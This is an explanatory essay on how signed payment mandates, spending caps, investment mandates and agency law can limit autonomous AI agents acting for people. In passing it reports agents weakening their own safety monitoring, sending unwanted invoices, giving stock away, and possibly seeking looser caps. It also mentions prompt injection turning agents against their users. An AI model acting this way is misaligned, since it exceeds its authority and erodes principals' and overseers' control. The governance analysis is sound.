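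Unattended agents seem to have done mostly routine work so far. When Anthropic had Claude rate actions on its API from 1 to 10, automated health checks on a timer scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Cryptocurrency trading for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real. A principal gives up little by letting an agent run health checks without her, but trading for profit is an open-ended task.

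A limit can also loosen without any principal deciding to loosen it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

Loose settings are fairly reasonable for experienced programmers because they watch the agent and step in, but an owner who is asleep can't do that. If the agent stops at three in the morning to ask for permission, the work waits until she wakes up. If she wants it finished by breakfast, then the evening before she has to grant every permission the agent might need, including some it probably won't use.

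## Signed payment permissions, expiring credentials and spending caps

An owner who wants her agent to shop overnight can sign a permission before bed and leave the shop and the payment company to check its limits. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a technical standard for such permissions. Google announced it in September 2025 and in April 2026 released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Google's example is an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

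AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message changes what a model does, so implementers must treat every agent as a potential attacker. The limits have to hold even when somebody has turned the agent against its user.

### Tokens, renewals and virtual cards

Most of these mechanisms are older than AI agents. When a scheduling app asks to read somebody's online calendar, it usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing her password. As *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains, the user consents and a server issues a token that records a scope and a duration. The token might let the app read her calendar, but not change it, for one hour. The calendar service enforces both limits by refusing any request outside that scope or after that hour.

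An app can often keep its access after the hour is up, because many services also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the app exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. The short expiry still limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token, and the user can normally withdraw her consent. But if she forgets about the app, a single click may give it access for months or years.

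A virtual card is a card number that a bank or payment company issues for a particular purpose, often with a cap, an expiry date or a single permitted merchant. Bottleneck Labs gave its July agent one with $100 on it. The issuer declines any payment above the cap, whatever the agent's reasons. But many caps reset, so a cap of $300 a month allows $3,600 a year. The issuer generally sees who is charging the card and how much, but little about what the customer wanted. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do.

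### A purchase made while the user is away

AP2 supplies that information in signed records. A payment mandate sets out what the agent may pay, and a checkout mandate sets out what it may buy. Either can be open, with limits but no particular purchase, or closed, covering one exact purchase. Changing a figure in a mandate after it is signed makes its digital signature invalid.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and its companion pages describe a purchase in the user's absence roughly as follows.

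1. The user tells the agent what she wants, and the agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A screen that runs ordinary code, for example in her phone's wallet app, shows her the drafts. She approves them with something like a fingerprint, and the software signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. Hours or weeks later, the agent fills a basket. The merchant signs the contents and the price.
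4. The agent signs a closed payment mandate with the exact payee, amount and card, and a closed checkout mandate for the same basket.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the signatures, compares the purchase with each of the user's payment limits, and releases a payment token for this purchase only if everything matches.
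6. The merchant checks the basket against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment. Each returns a signed receipt.

All of this checking must happen in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. This applies even to a merchant whose sales assistant is an AI agent. A tricked or confused agent can still sign a closed payment mandate for $90, but the wallet won't release the money if the user's limit is $60.

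A wallet or merchant that doesn't recognize one of the limits must refuse the purchase, and the agent can then ask the user to approve it directly. Merchants can also require this approval in other cases, for example when the user's request doesn't name a specific product.

AP2 allows one company to do several of these jobs, which makes the checks less independent. In one arrangement, the company that supplies the agent shows the user the terms on its own screen and signs for her, and the merchant relies on that company's assurance that she agreed. AP2 requires the company to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, since otherwise the agent could write its own permissions.

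### The limits a user can set

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints, or machine-checked limits, on payments.

| Constraint | Test |
|---|---|
| Allowed payees | The merchant is on the user's list |
| Amount range | The payment is between a minimum and a maximum |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within any maximum |
| Budget | Past payments plus this one stay within a total |
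| Execution date | The payment falls between two dates |
| Payment instruments | The card or account is on the user's list |
| Payment initiation providers | The company that starts the payment is on the user's list |
| Reference | The payment belongs to the checkout mandate that the user approved with it |

Open checkout mandates have two constraints of their own, a list of merchants and a list of acceptable products with quantities.

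AP2 also recommends giving open payment mandates the shortest expiry that still lets the agent complete its task. The mandate in its published example lasts exactly an hour. The recommendation is good for a bounded task such as buying concert tickets, where the shortest workable expiry might be the end of the day the tickets go on sale. But a standing instruction has no completion date, so the user can't choose an expiry this way.

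A user can leave out most of these limits, including the total, the maximum number of payments and the expiry date. Two of them also can't be enforced without a record of earlier payments, which is needed, for example, to tell whether a new payment exceeds the total. According to its documentation, Farigate, a product that checks agents' payments, records AP2's budget and recurrence limits but doesn't yet enforce them, so it wouldn't stop an agent from exceeding a $300 total that the user had signed.

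AP2 is unclear about the units of its spending caps. It defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but the accompanying example is 100.50, and the definition of the total gives no unit. If a developer enters 30000 to mean $300 and the software expects dollars, the agent is allowed to spend $30,000.

### Eight weeks of coffee

Suppose an office manager wants her agent to keep the kitchen supplied with coffee. She signs an open payment mandate that names three merchants and allows at most $60 per order, one order a week, and a total of eight orders and $300. The table shows how the wallet checks two of the agent's orders.

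| Check | Week 3, $52 to the second merchant | Week 7, $48 to the first merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant on the list | Yes | Yes |
| At most $60 | Yes | Yes |
| A week since the last order | Yes | Yes |
| At most eight orders | Third order | Seventh order |
| At most $300 in total | $92 + $52 = $144 | $258 + $48 = $306 |
| Result | The wallet releases the payment | The wallet refuses |

The refused order is cheaper than the accepted one and passes every other check. Only the running total stops it.

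If each order may cost $m$, the agent may place $n$ orders, and the total may not exceed $B$, the most it can spend is

$$E=\min(B,\;n\,m)=\min(\$300,\;8\times\$60)=\$300.$$

Without the total cap, the agent could spend up to $480. A total cap can also fail if it counts the wrong thing. Dakota, a payment company, offers similar permissions for agents, with caps that cover either all payees together or each payee separately. It warns that confusing the two is the most common way to authorize too much. If the manager's $300 cap applied to each of her three merchants, it would allow $900 in total. The limits on orders would still stop the agent at $480, but the cap would not hold total spending to $300.

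Now suppose that the permission renews itself every eight weeks. After $k$ terms the agent can have spent

$$E_k=k\,\min(B,\;n\,m),$$

which is $2,100 after seven terms, or a little over a year, and has no ceiling as $k$ grows. AP2 doesn't provide for automatic renewal, because each new open payment mandate needs the user's consent. She can get much the same result by allowing weekly orders and leaving out the number of orders, the total and the expiry date.

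| What she signs | Signatures in eight weeks | Most the agent can spend on one signature |
|---|---|---|
| Each order separately | 8 | $60 |
| Four weeks at a time, $150 in total | 2 | $150 |
| Eight weeks, $300 in total | 1 | $300 |
| Eight weeks, no total | 1 | $480 |
| Weekly orders with no end date or total | 1 | No ceiling |

The total also applies only to payments under the same payment mandate. If she later signs a second mandate for $300, its count starts at zero, and permissions for stationery and cleaning have their own totals. To cap everything together, she could restrict all of them to one virtual card with its own limit.

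Version 0.2 handles repeat orders awkwardly. Its rule against double spending forbids an agent from presenting an open payment mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the last attempt. Read literally, that rules out the second week's coffee, even though the recurrence constraint exists to allow it. AP2's check on products doesn't let one open checkout mandate cover several checkouts either, and leaves that to a future extension that would have to prevent duplicate orders. So the coffee example works on the payment side, but a developer would still have to decide how the agent proves each week that it is buying coffee.

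### Valid purchases that nobody wanted

A signature proves that the user agreed to the limits and that nobody has altered them, but not that the agent chose well within them. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security test of AP2 purchases with the user present, points out that the signed records protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that leads to it. Someone who influences that reasoning can therefore produce a transaction that passes every check but isn't what the user meant.

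AP2's designers expected this and rely on the constraints to limit the damage. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) objects that the standard doesn't guarantee this protection, which depends on how each developer sets up the system. AP2's sample code for purchases made while the user is absent fills in a list of payees and an amount range, but the sample for purchases made with the user present leaves the constraints empty. A user who is present sees the exact basket before she approves it, which partly makes up for the missing constraints if she reads it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) offers implementers a scanner for security problems in their systems.

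Ordinary mistakes can also get past these controls. A wallet would have paid for the 6,000 napkins that Mona ordered for Andon's café if the wholesaler had been an approved payee and the bill had been under the spending cap. A list of approved products and quantities could have stopped the order, but only if someone had considered napkins beforehand.

Actions other than purchases don't involve a payment mandate. Even the tightest spending limits wouldn't have blocked any of the invoices or unwanted emails that Qwen sent, and they wouldn't stop an agent from accepting a long supply contract. AP2 says its model of authorization could apply more generally, and it lets developers define new kinds of signed permission. But version 0.2 covers only checkouts and payments.

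### Why "keep the office running" doesn't fit

A constraint is a test that code can run on the record of a purchase, which contains the payee, amount, date and product numbers. Whether the purchase helps keep an office running depends on facts the record doesn't contain, such as whether the printer works, how much paper is left and how many staff are on holiday.

Suppose the manager writes the instruction as constraints as well as she can. She lists an office supplier, a cleaning company and a coffee merchant, and allows up to $400 an order and $2,000 a month. One night a pipe bursts, and a plumber who isn't on the list wants $350. The wallet blocks the payment, though she would have made it without hesitation. The next morning, the wallet allows the agent to spend $390 on toner for a printer that the office threw out in the spring.

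She could allow any merchant, which would permit the plumber but also every other seller who charges less than $400. Or she could add a plumber, a locksmith and an electrician to the list and still leave somebody out. People often give open-ended instructions because they can't write a complete list.

She might want to add a rule that the agent may buy only what the office needs. AP2 lets developers invent constraints, but each must have a defined evaluation method, and the check must run in deterministic code. A language model could judge whether the office needs toner, but the limit would then depend on the model's judgment, which AP2's designers set out to avoid.

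Some needs can be measured. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026) proposes a family of constraints on the circumstances around a purchase, since the existing ones describe only the transaction. Such a rule might allow a toner order only when a stock system reports fewer than two cartridges. This would be an improvement for routine supplies if the stock system is accurate. It wouldn't help with the plumber, because nobody has sensors for every possible emergency.

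A workable compromise is to split the instruction. The manager signs payment mandates for coffee, paper and cleaning, and the agent asks her about everything else. This limits the routine purchases, but the agent has to wake her if a pipe bursts at night.

### Permissions for other work and other agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed signed permissions for agents' work in general some months before Google announced AP2. In its example, a user who wants an agent to book a holiday authorizes it at particular booking services, which store her card securely and enforce a spending limit, so she doesn't have to paste her card number and a budget into the prompt.

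The proposal adds a delegation credential to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. The credential identifies the agent, the person behind it and what that person permits, and a website can verify all three. A user could issue separate credentials for work and personal matters, so that a service can refuse an agent that tries to use information from work documents in a personal form.

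The credential can also list the agent's limitations for the website. In another of their examples, a physician's agent logs in to a medical portal with an ordinary account. The agent can't process video, so it bases a diagnosis on the written notes alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent had used a credential that included this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

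South and colleagues also propose a way to translate permissions from everyday language into access rules that software can enforce. That would help users who will never write such rules themselves. But software will enforce a bad translation as strictly as a good one, so someone still has to catch errors, such as "help with my travel" becoming permission to cancel flights.

Agents that delegate to other agents are harder to accommodate. The AP2 specification treats passing permission from one shopping agent to another as possible in principle, but version 0.2 doesn't cover it. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, explains that OAuth assumes a person consents at the time and access passes in a single step from one program to one service. Developers who apply it to agents unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the user's own token, which makes the agent and the user indistinguishable,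 or give it a broad key that doesn't expire.

Like Tomašev and colleagues, the review recommends that each agent pass on only part of its own access, which it calls scope attenuation. Suppose the manager's agent gave a helper $40 of the coffee money. To verify the permission, the merchant would need to see every step from the manager to the helper, and no widely used token format records those steps. Even with such a format, somebody would have to track the helpers' total spending, as in Skyfall's case. *Overlaying Governance* adds that an OAuth token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it, so the token can't reflect a change in circumstances an hour later.

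### Draft standards and few purchases

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, took over AP2 when Google donated it in April. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its Payments Technical Working Group, which is developing specifications for purchases by agents. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group deals with how users delegate to agents in general and how services distinguish a user's actions from an agent's. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at its launch.

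The payments group is also working from Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and contributed at the same time. FIDO's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes AP2 as defining who may do what on whose behalf, and Verifiable Intent as the evidence that the user agreed. That evidence is a chain of signed records, of which a merchant and a bank can each see only the part they need. In a dispute over the refused $48 order, for example, the bank could verify the manager's $300 total without seeing her coffee preferences.

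*The Paypers* reports that Mastercard also has business procurement in mind, where companies delegate spending to automated systems. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes the specification as a draft, version 0.1. Mastercard has announced that it will build the specification into Agent Pay, its service for agents' purchases.

There are a few signs of use. ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post from a company in the same market, reports that Mastercard and Santander completed Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent in March 2026. But AP2's sample programs use mock payment companies, and its documentation still describes truly autonomous purchases as something for the near future. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry had not yet resolved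 how to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

AP2 also has competitors. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a winner, since there probably won't be one. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) describes an effort to make the different systems work together. If the systems don't transfer limits accurately, a signed $300 limit on total spending under one standard could reach a merchant using another as an approval to pay with no limit attached.

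### Who chooses the caps

AP2 sets no maximum for any payment or total. The agent drafts the figures and the user approves them. An agent that has learned to finish jobs without interruption has a reason to request $100 an order when $60 would be enough, or a permission lasting six months when eight weeks would be enough. The screen shows the true terms, but users can still sign without reading them, and people who sign often may get as used to it as programmers do to approval prompts.

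The companies involved don't obviously gain from low caps. A merchant loses a sale when a wallet refuses an order, and a card network usually earns money from payments that go through. They have reasons to avoid fraud and disputes, and a bank can demand extra confirmation of a payment it finds suspicious. But fraud and disputes are unlikely when a satisfied customer authorizes more coffee than she needs.

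In a report by Mastercard, only one in ten people were willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. They may allow more after twenty successful orders, since experienced users of Claude Code skip approval prompts more often than newcomers do. A low initial cap is also enough for an agent that buys coffee, but an agent that runs a growing shop will need to place larger orders, and its owner will have good business reasons to raise the limit.

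Expiry dates create a similar pressure toward longer permissions. If the permission expires on a Friday evening, the kitchen has no coffee on Monday, and the manager learns that a longer permission would have saved her the trouble. Eight weekly orders need a permission lasting just over seven weeks, because the eighth order comes 49 days after the first. Few people will work that out when they can also select a year.

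Payment companies can make increases in an agent's spending limits harder to overlook. When a Dakota customer changes the type of payee in a permission, she must also set a total spending limit if there isn't one already, and the agent's earlier spending still counts towards it. Dakota also keeps old versions of the permission, which show how the limits have changed. Under AP2, by contrast, a newly signed payment mandate starts a new count of spending.

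The manager's order in week seven failed because it would have put her $6 over the $300 cap. She could approve that purchase herself and keep the cap at $300, or raise the cap to $306. If she raises it to a round number like $500, her agent will never reach it, since eight orders of $60 come to $480.

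## Investment managers and other human agents with discretion

Pension funds and governments have been telling investment managers to make as much money as possible since long before AI, and the managers buy and sell without asking the client about each trade. The office manager could list what her coffee agent might buy, but a pension fund hires an investment manager largely because it doesn't know what to buy. So it signs an investment mandate, a contract that sets the manager's goals and limits.

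Norway's oil fund is a large example. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance tells parliament in *The Management of the Government Pension Fund in 2016* (2017) that Norges Bank, which manages the fund, seeks the "highest possible return, net of costs" within limits that the ministry sets. This goal is as open-ended as any goal Andon or Bottleneck gave an AI agent.

### What an investment mandate limits

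The table gives typical terms for a manager of British shares, with invented figures.

| Term | Example | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Beat the benchmark by 1 point a year over three years | The client may dismiss a manager who misses it |
| Benchmark | An index of British shares | Both sides compare results with it |
| Permitted assets | Listed British shares and cash, no borrowing | Software can block a forbidden order |
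| Concentration limit | At most 5% of the portfolio in one company | Software can block an order that would exceed it |
| Risk limit | Tracking error of at most 3 points | Both sides estimate it from the holdings or past returns |
| Reporting | A valuation every quarter | The client has to read it |
| Termination | One month's notice | The client moves the money elsewhere |

Tracking error measures how far a portfolio's return tends to stray from the benchmark's. If $r_p$ is the portfolio's yearly return and $r_b$ the benchmark's, it is the standard deviation of the difference:

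$$TE=\operatorname{sd}(r_p-r_b).$$

With a tracking error of 3 percentage points, the difference between a fund's return and its index's return would fall within 3 points of the average difference in about two years out of three. A manager can keep tracking error low by holding nearly the same shares as the index, and it rises as she puts more of the fund into a few companies.

IPE, a pensions magazine, reports that Norges Bank may deviate by up to 1.25 percentage points from a benchmark of 70% shares and 30% bonds. On a fund of 21,300 billion kroner, that is about 266 billion. Norway's finance ministry raised the limit from 1 point in 2016. It kept the limit unchanged after a review ten years later, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* (2026).

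The limit was raised only once in a decade, a good record for a constraint on an agent seeking the highest possible return. One likely reason is that Norges Bank can trade freely within it, so the ministry doesn't face a stream of requests that it could stop by loosening the limit. Changing the limit also takes a formal decision by a ministry that answers to parliament, whereas a user of Claude Code can change a rule in the middle of a job.

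The fund's investment mandate also covers limits that drift without anyone changing them. When share prices rise faster than bond prices, shares become a larger part of the benchmark. Under the version from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance (2017), Norges Bank must tell the ministry immediately if shares exceed 74% of the benchmark, and rebalancing follows at the end of the next month.

Norges Bank uses outside firms as agents to run parts of the portfolio. SWFI's *Norway SWF Reveals 47 Billion NOK in Excess Return from Fund Managers* explains that the shares stayed in accounts in the bank's name and the firms received only the right to buy and sell, so a firm could trade badly but couldn't take the money. The bank also chose all its managers again every year, and it immediately reviewed any manager whose average return relative to the benchmark, divided by its volatility, was less than −1.5.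 With volatility of 4 percentage points, a manager would trigger a review by trailing the benchmark by more than 6 points a year.

### Unilever against Merrill Lynch

Unilever's pension fund also set a numerical target in its contract with Mercury Asset Management, which Merrill Lynch bought in November 1997, and a dispute over what the target meant reached London's High Court. According to the law firm CMS, the terms for the portfolio of British shares were to beat the benchmark by 1% over rolling three-year periods and to fall no more than 3% below it over any four consecutive quarters.

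In 1997 the portfolio returned 9.9% while the benchmark returned 17.8%, according to PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001). The gap of 7.9 points was more than twice the tolerance. The portfolio fell behind again in the first quarter of 1998, returning 9.8% against the benchmark's 11.2%. Unilever took its business elsewhere that March and later sued for £130 million.

Euromoney's *Fund management* reports that Mercury made £200 million for the fund in 1997 on an account of £1 billion, and that Unilever claimed Mercury could have made £110 million more by doing as the fund asked. Euromoney puts the deviation from the benchmark at 10.5%. That figure may cover all fifteen months, since the returns PLANSPONSOR reports compound to a gap of 10.3 points over that period.

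Unilever's barrister called the portfolio manager, Alistair Lennard, a "wild card". Lennard had bet more heavily than his colleagues on industrial companies and against British banks. Mercury replaced him in mid-1997, but results got worse. PLANSPONSOR reports that risk control at Mercury was sometimes little more than a tap on the shoulder.

Merrill argued in its defence that Unilever knew how its manager worked. The minutes of the trustees' meetings didn't mention a downside tolerance. Wendy Mayall, the pension fund's chief investment officer, admitted she had only "cast her eye over" a crucial performance report. A former trustee testified that the trustees knew Mercury invested in a limited number of companies but didn't realize how risky that was. The judge suggested that the targets were "nebulous".

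One risk specialist told PLANSPONSOR that the 3% was really a tracking error. This matters because a manager can exceed a tolerance by bad luck. Suppose Mercury's results followed a bell curve, averaging 1 point above the benchmark with a tracking error of 3 points. It would then fall more than 3 points short of the benchmark in about one year in eleven, and at least 7.9 points short less than once in 600 years. The wording could therefore have decided a dispute over a narrow miss, but it hardly excuses a shortfall of 7.9 points.

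Merrill settled during the trial in December 2001, without admitting fault, for a reported sum of about £70 million, so the judge never ruled. CMS argues that missing an investment objective is not in itself a breach of contract, because the objective isn't a guarantee. Unilever would have had to prove that a competent manager wouldn't have done so badly and that negligence caused the shortfall.

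A tolerance for results is a weak limit because no manager controls what the market does, and the client learns of a breach only after it has happened. A cap on the share of the portfolio in any one company or industry limits what the manager does, and anyone with a list of the holdings can check it the same day. If Unilever's trustees didn't understand the danger of a concentrated portfolio, such a cap would have helped them more than a report they had to interpret.

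Dismissing the manager didn't require a court, but it came fifteen months after the slide began and didn't guarantee that the replacement would do better. Just Food reports that Unilever dropped the next manager, J.P. Morgan, after two years of disappointing results.

### A warning that clients can't switch off

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires a firm managing a client's portfolio to tell the client when the portfolio falls 10% below its value at the start of a reporting period, and again at each further multiple of 10%, as ESMA (2016), the EU's securities regulator, explains. If a portfolio starts the period at €1 million, the first warnings come at €900,000 and €800,000.

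According to ESMA (2017), a firm and its client can't agree to use a higher threshold. A client who finds the messages annoying can ignore them but can't opt out of them. ESMA said the same year that the duty covered professional clients as well as retail ones.

The warning would have done nothing for Unilever, whose portfolio rose by 9.9% in its worst year. It detects losses and not missed gains. It also starts afresh with each reporting period. If a portfolio loses 9% in each of four quarterly periods, it ends the year with

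$$0.91^4\approx 0.69$$

of its opening value, a loss of 31%, without once setting off the warning. The client would still see the losses in the regular reports. The fault is the same as in a spending cap that resets every month.

### What a short instruction authorizes

Most people who act for others have instructions less detailed than an investment mandate. In common-law countries, the law of agency supplies rules for what those instructions leave out. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarizes American agency law, and courts often follow it.

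An agent has actual authority to act if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants her to. That authority covers more than the literal instruction. Open Casebook, a teaching text, gives the example of someone asked to fix a car's brakes. The request lets him turn a wrench anticlockwise without asking permission, but it doesn't let him open a laboratory for new braking technology.

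*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies these rules to an example in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify the site, products or customers. A human agent would have to infer what the principal reasonably wants and sometimes go back and ask. Her duty of loyalty would also forbid her from exploiting gaps in the instruction for her own benefit. Kolt would like AI agents to be similarly unsure of their goals, so that they ask more often. But the trend has been toward asking less. AutoGPT asked for consent before certain actions, and Kolt reports that its developers planned to relax this gradually.

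Even "make as much money as you can" therefore has unstated limits when the agent is human. An employee who sent strangers invoices for work they hadn't ordered, as Qwen did in Bottleneck's trial, would struggle to show that she reasonably thought her employer wanted that. Her duty to obey also covers only lawful instructions, so an order to do "what it takes" wouldn't oblige her to fix prices.

The law also restricts blanket permission. A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an agent selling her own goods to him. But the agent must disclose the important facts, and the consent must cover either a particular act or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A user who allows a coding agent to run any shell command gives much vaguer consent.

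### Limits that outsiders can't see

All of this concerns the relationship between the principal and the agent. Suppose the grocery shop has a human manager, and the owner privately tells her never to order more than £500 of stock at a time. For a year she orders from one wholesaler, and the owner pays every bill. Then she orders £2,000 of crisps from the same wholesaler. She has broken her duty to stay within her authority, but the wholesaler can probably still make the owner pay.

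The reason is apparent authority, which an agent has when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that she may act for the principal. The agent's own assurances aren't enough. Here the owner appointed a manager and paid her bills for a year, and nobody told the wholesaler about the £500. The belief must be reasonable, though, and the customer who got an office vending agent to promise him a Cybertruck for $1 could hardly have thought that its owners had approved the sale.

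In *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), an English court made a brewery pay for cigars that the manager of its beerhouse had bought on credit, although the brewery had forbidden him to do so. The brewery had left the manager's name over the door, and the supplier didn't know the brewery existed. The court held the brewery liable because beerhouse managers normally buy such things. The Restatement has a similar rule, under which a hidden principal can't rely on private instructions that give an agent less authority than an outsider would expect.

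This matters for anyone who relies on a sentence in a prompt to limit an AI agent. The agent may email a supplier from the shop's address and quote the shop's account number, but the supplier won't see the instruction file. The signed permissions in payment systems have an advantage because a merchant who has seen a limit can't reasonably believe that it doesn't exist.

### How authority ends

A principal can revoke an agent's actual authority at any time, even after promising not to, with narrow exceptions such as powers given as security for a debt. Authority also ends at an agreed date, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer want her to act. Under the Institute's previous Restatement, authority with no agreed end date lapsed after a reasonable time. An agent has to notice when these rules apply, and software left running doesn't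 follow them by default.

| Event | A human agent's actual authority | A software agent left running |
|---|---|---|
| The principal revokes it | Ends once the agent has notice | Stops when somebody halts the program or cancels its credentials |
| The agreed term runs out | Ends | Stops if its credentials expire too |
| The principal dies | Ends once the agent has notice | The timer keeps firing |
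| The principal permanently loses mental capacity | Ends once the agent has notice, unless a document provides otherwise | The timer keeps firing |
| The agent dies | Ends | The operator can install another model and carry on |

The last row describes something that has already happened. Andon's Luna has run on at least two models without needing to be reappointed, whereas a shop that lost its human manager would have to choose a new one.

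Apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends. It lasts until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal. An owner who cancels her agent's card but leaves its email account open should therefore also write to her suppliers to say that the agent no longer acts for her.

### Powers of attorney

Some principals want an agent's authority to continue if they become incapacitated. A power of attorney is a document that lets somebody act in the principal's place, for example by managing her bank accounts or business. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a model law for American states, supplies rules for cases the document doesn't cover.

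An earlier model law presumed that a power of attorney ended when the principal lost capacity, unless the document made it "durable". The Uniform Act reverses the presumption because its drafters thought most principals want a durable power, to avoid having a court appoint a guardian. They also kept a rule that a power doesn't expire with time, so one signed twenty years ago is still good unless it says otherwise. A power does end when its purpose is accomplished, which limits a power to sell a house but not an open-ended instruction.

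The drafters loosened the default to match what most principals wanted, which is much the same reason the makers of coding agents loosened theirs. The drawback is that the agent keeps her power even after the principal can no longer watch her. To compensate, the Act requires her to keep records and lets specified other people ask a court to review her conduct.

The Act also makes it easier for outsiders to rely on an agent. In a survey of lawyers, 63% reported occasional difficulty in getting others to accept powers of attorney, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. The Act therefore lets someone who accepts a notarized power in good faith treat it as valid if they don't know that it has ended or that the agent is exceeding it, which leaves the risk with the principal. AP2's designers did the opposite and had merchants and wallets check every purchase, which takes almost no effort for software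 but would be a burden for a bank clerk.

Yet even when a principal lets her agent do everything she could do herself, the agent still needs separate, express permission to make gifts, create or change a trust, change who inherits an account, or pass on the agent's authority to somebody else. The Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) makes this list law. On the Act's standard form, the principal must initial each of these powers separately, below a warning. The drafters required express permission because these acts endanger the principal's property and her plans for it.

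This is the most useful idea in the section for anyone designing AI agents. People can give general authority without having to foresee every good use of it. The only exceptions are a few acts that could do great damage and that people rarely mean to include in a general instruction. A similar list for "run the shop" might include giving stock away, creating subagents, signing contracts longer than a few months, and changing the agent's own limits. Claudius gave away a PlayStation after being told to make a profit, and Steve's orchestrator assigns tasks to other agents all day. Human agents need authority to appoint subagents, and Kolt finds only two usual sources for it, a sign of consent from the principal or an emergency in which the agent can't reach her.

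A list of forbidden acts works better in software than in law, because a program can refuse to send a gift, while a court can only cancel it or order the agent to repay it afterwards, if the principal's family finds out in time. But somebody has to write the list, and as the example of the office manager's plumber shows, an owner may sometimes want a forbidden act done at three in the morning.

### Tool or agent

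American law generally doesn't allow an AI agent to have authority in the legal sense, though the discussion so far has treated it as if it could. Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement that computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", like a typewriter. Some statutes use the term "electronic agent", but Kleinberger calls it an oxymoron in a textbook on agency law (2011). Since 2000, American federal law has accepted that software can form a valid contract, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds.

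A case against Air Canada tested the idea that a program might be responsible for what it says. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. When he asked for the money, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In 2024 a small claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low 2024), held that the chatbot was just part of the company's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the case was about careless information, so it didn't settle what happens when an AI agent signs a contract.

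California's legislature took a similar position in 2025 with Assembly Bill 316, which prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm.

Treating an AI agent as a tool is often stricter on the user than agency law would be. If an AI agent had ordered the £2,000 of crisps and the law treated it as a tool, the order would be the owner's own. Her £500 instruction would be irrelevant, although she might escape liability if the wholesaler must have known that the order was a mistake. If the law treated the program as her agent, she could argue that it had exceeded both its actual and its apparent authority. Kolt cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman for the view that agency law therefore stops helping just when AI systems act beyond their users' control. An outsider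 can usually sue a human agent who acts without authority, but a program has no money to pay damages.

Not everyone accepts the tool view. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a July survey, includes a call to amend agency law to recognize computer programs as agents. It also notes that nearly all of this debate relies on common law and leaves out civil, religious and customary law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) would treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, such as agents exceeding their authority, rather than apply it directly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) would use agency law to train models to behave like good agents, but does not advocate legal personhood for them. The last two proposals seem safer for outsiders because they use agency law's standards without giving the user a new excuse.

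### What a human agent can lose

Merrill Lynch paid about £70 million, Mercury lost a large client, and Lennard's conduct became a matter of public record. Fear of such consequences is a large part of what controls human agents. Kolt doubts that it can control AI agents. A model has no savings to lose, and a share of the profits would not motivate it. Designers could make a model pursue its own financial gain, but it would then have the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control.

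Later experiments complicate this a little. In Andon's vending simulation, some Claude models did respond to possible penalties, at least when these could affect the balance they were told to maximize. A fine deducted from that balance might deter them, but it would have to be automatic and certain, unlike a lawsuit that arrives three years later.

Kolt also points out that lawyers and economists built their remedies mainly for agents who put their own interests first, while AI agents often fail because they aren't capable enough. Mona's 6,000 napkins are an example, since a threat of dismissal would not have kept an earlier order in the model's context window.

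AI agents are harder to monitor than human managers in some ways and easier in others. Kolt worries that they act too fast and too strangely for people to follow, and proposes identifiers for agents, continuous surveillance and logs. Software can record everything an AI agent does, which nobody could do with Lennard. But a fuller record helps only if the principal reads it carefully, and Unilever's trustees already had a report that showed the trouble.

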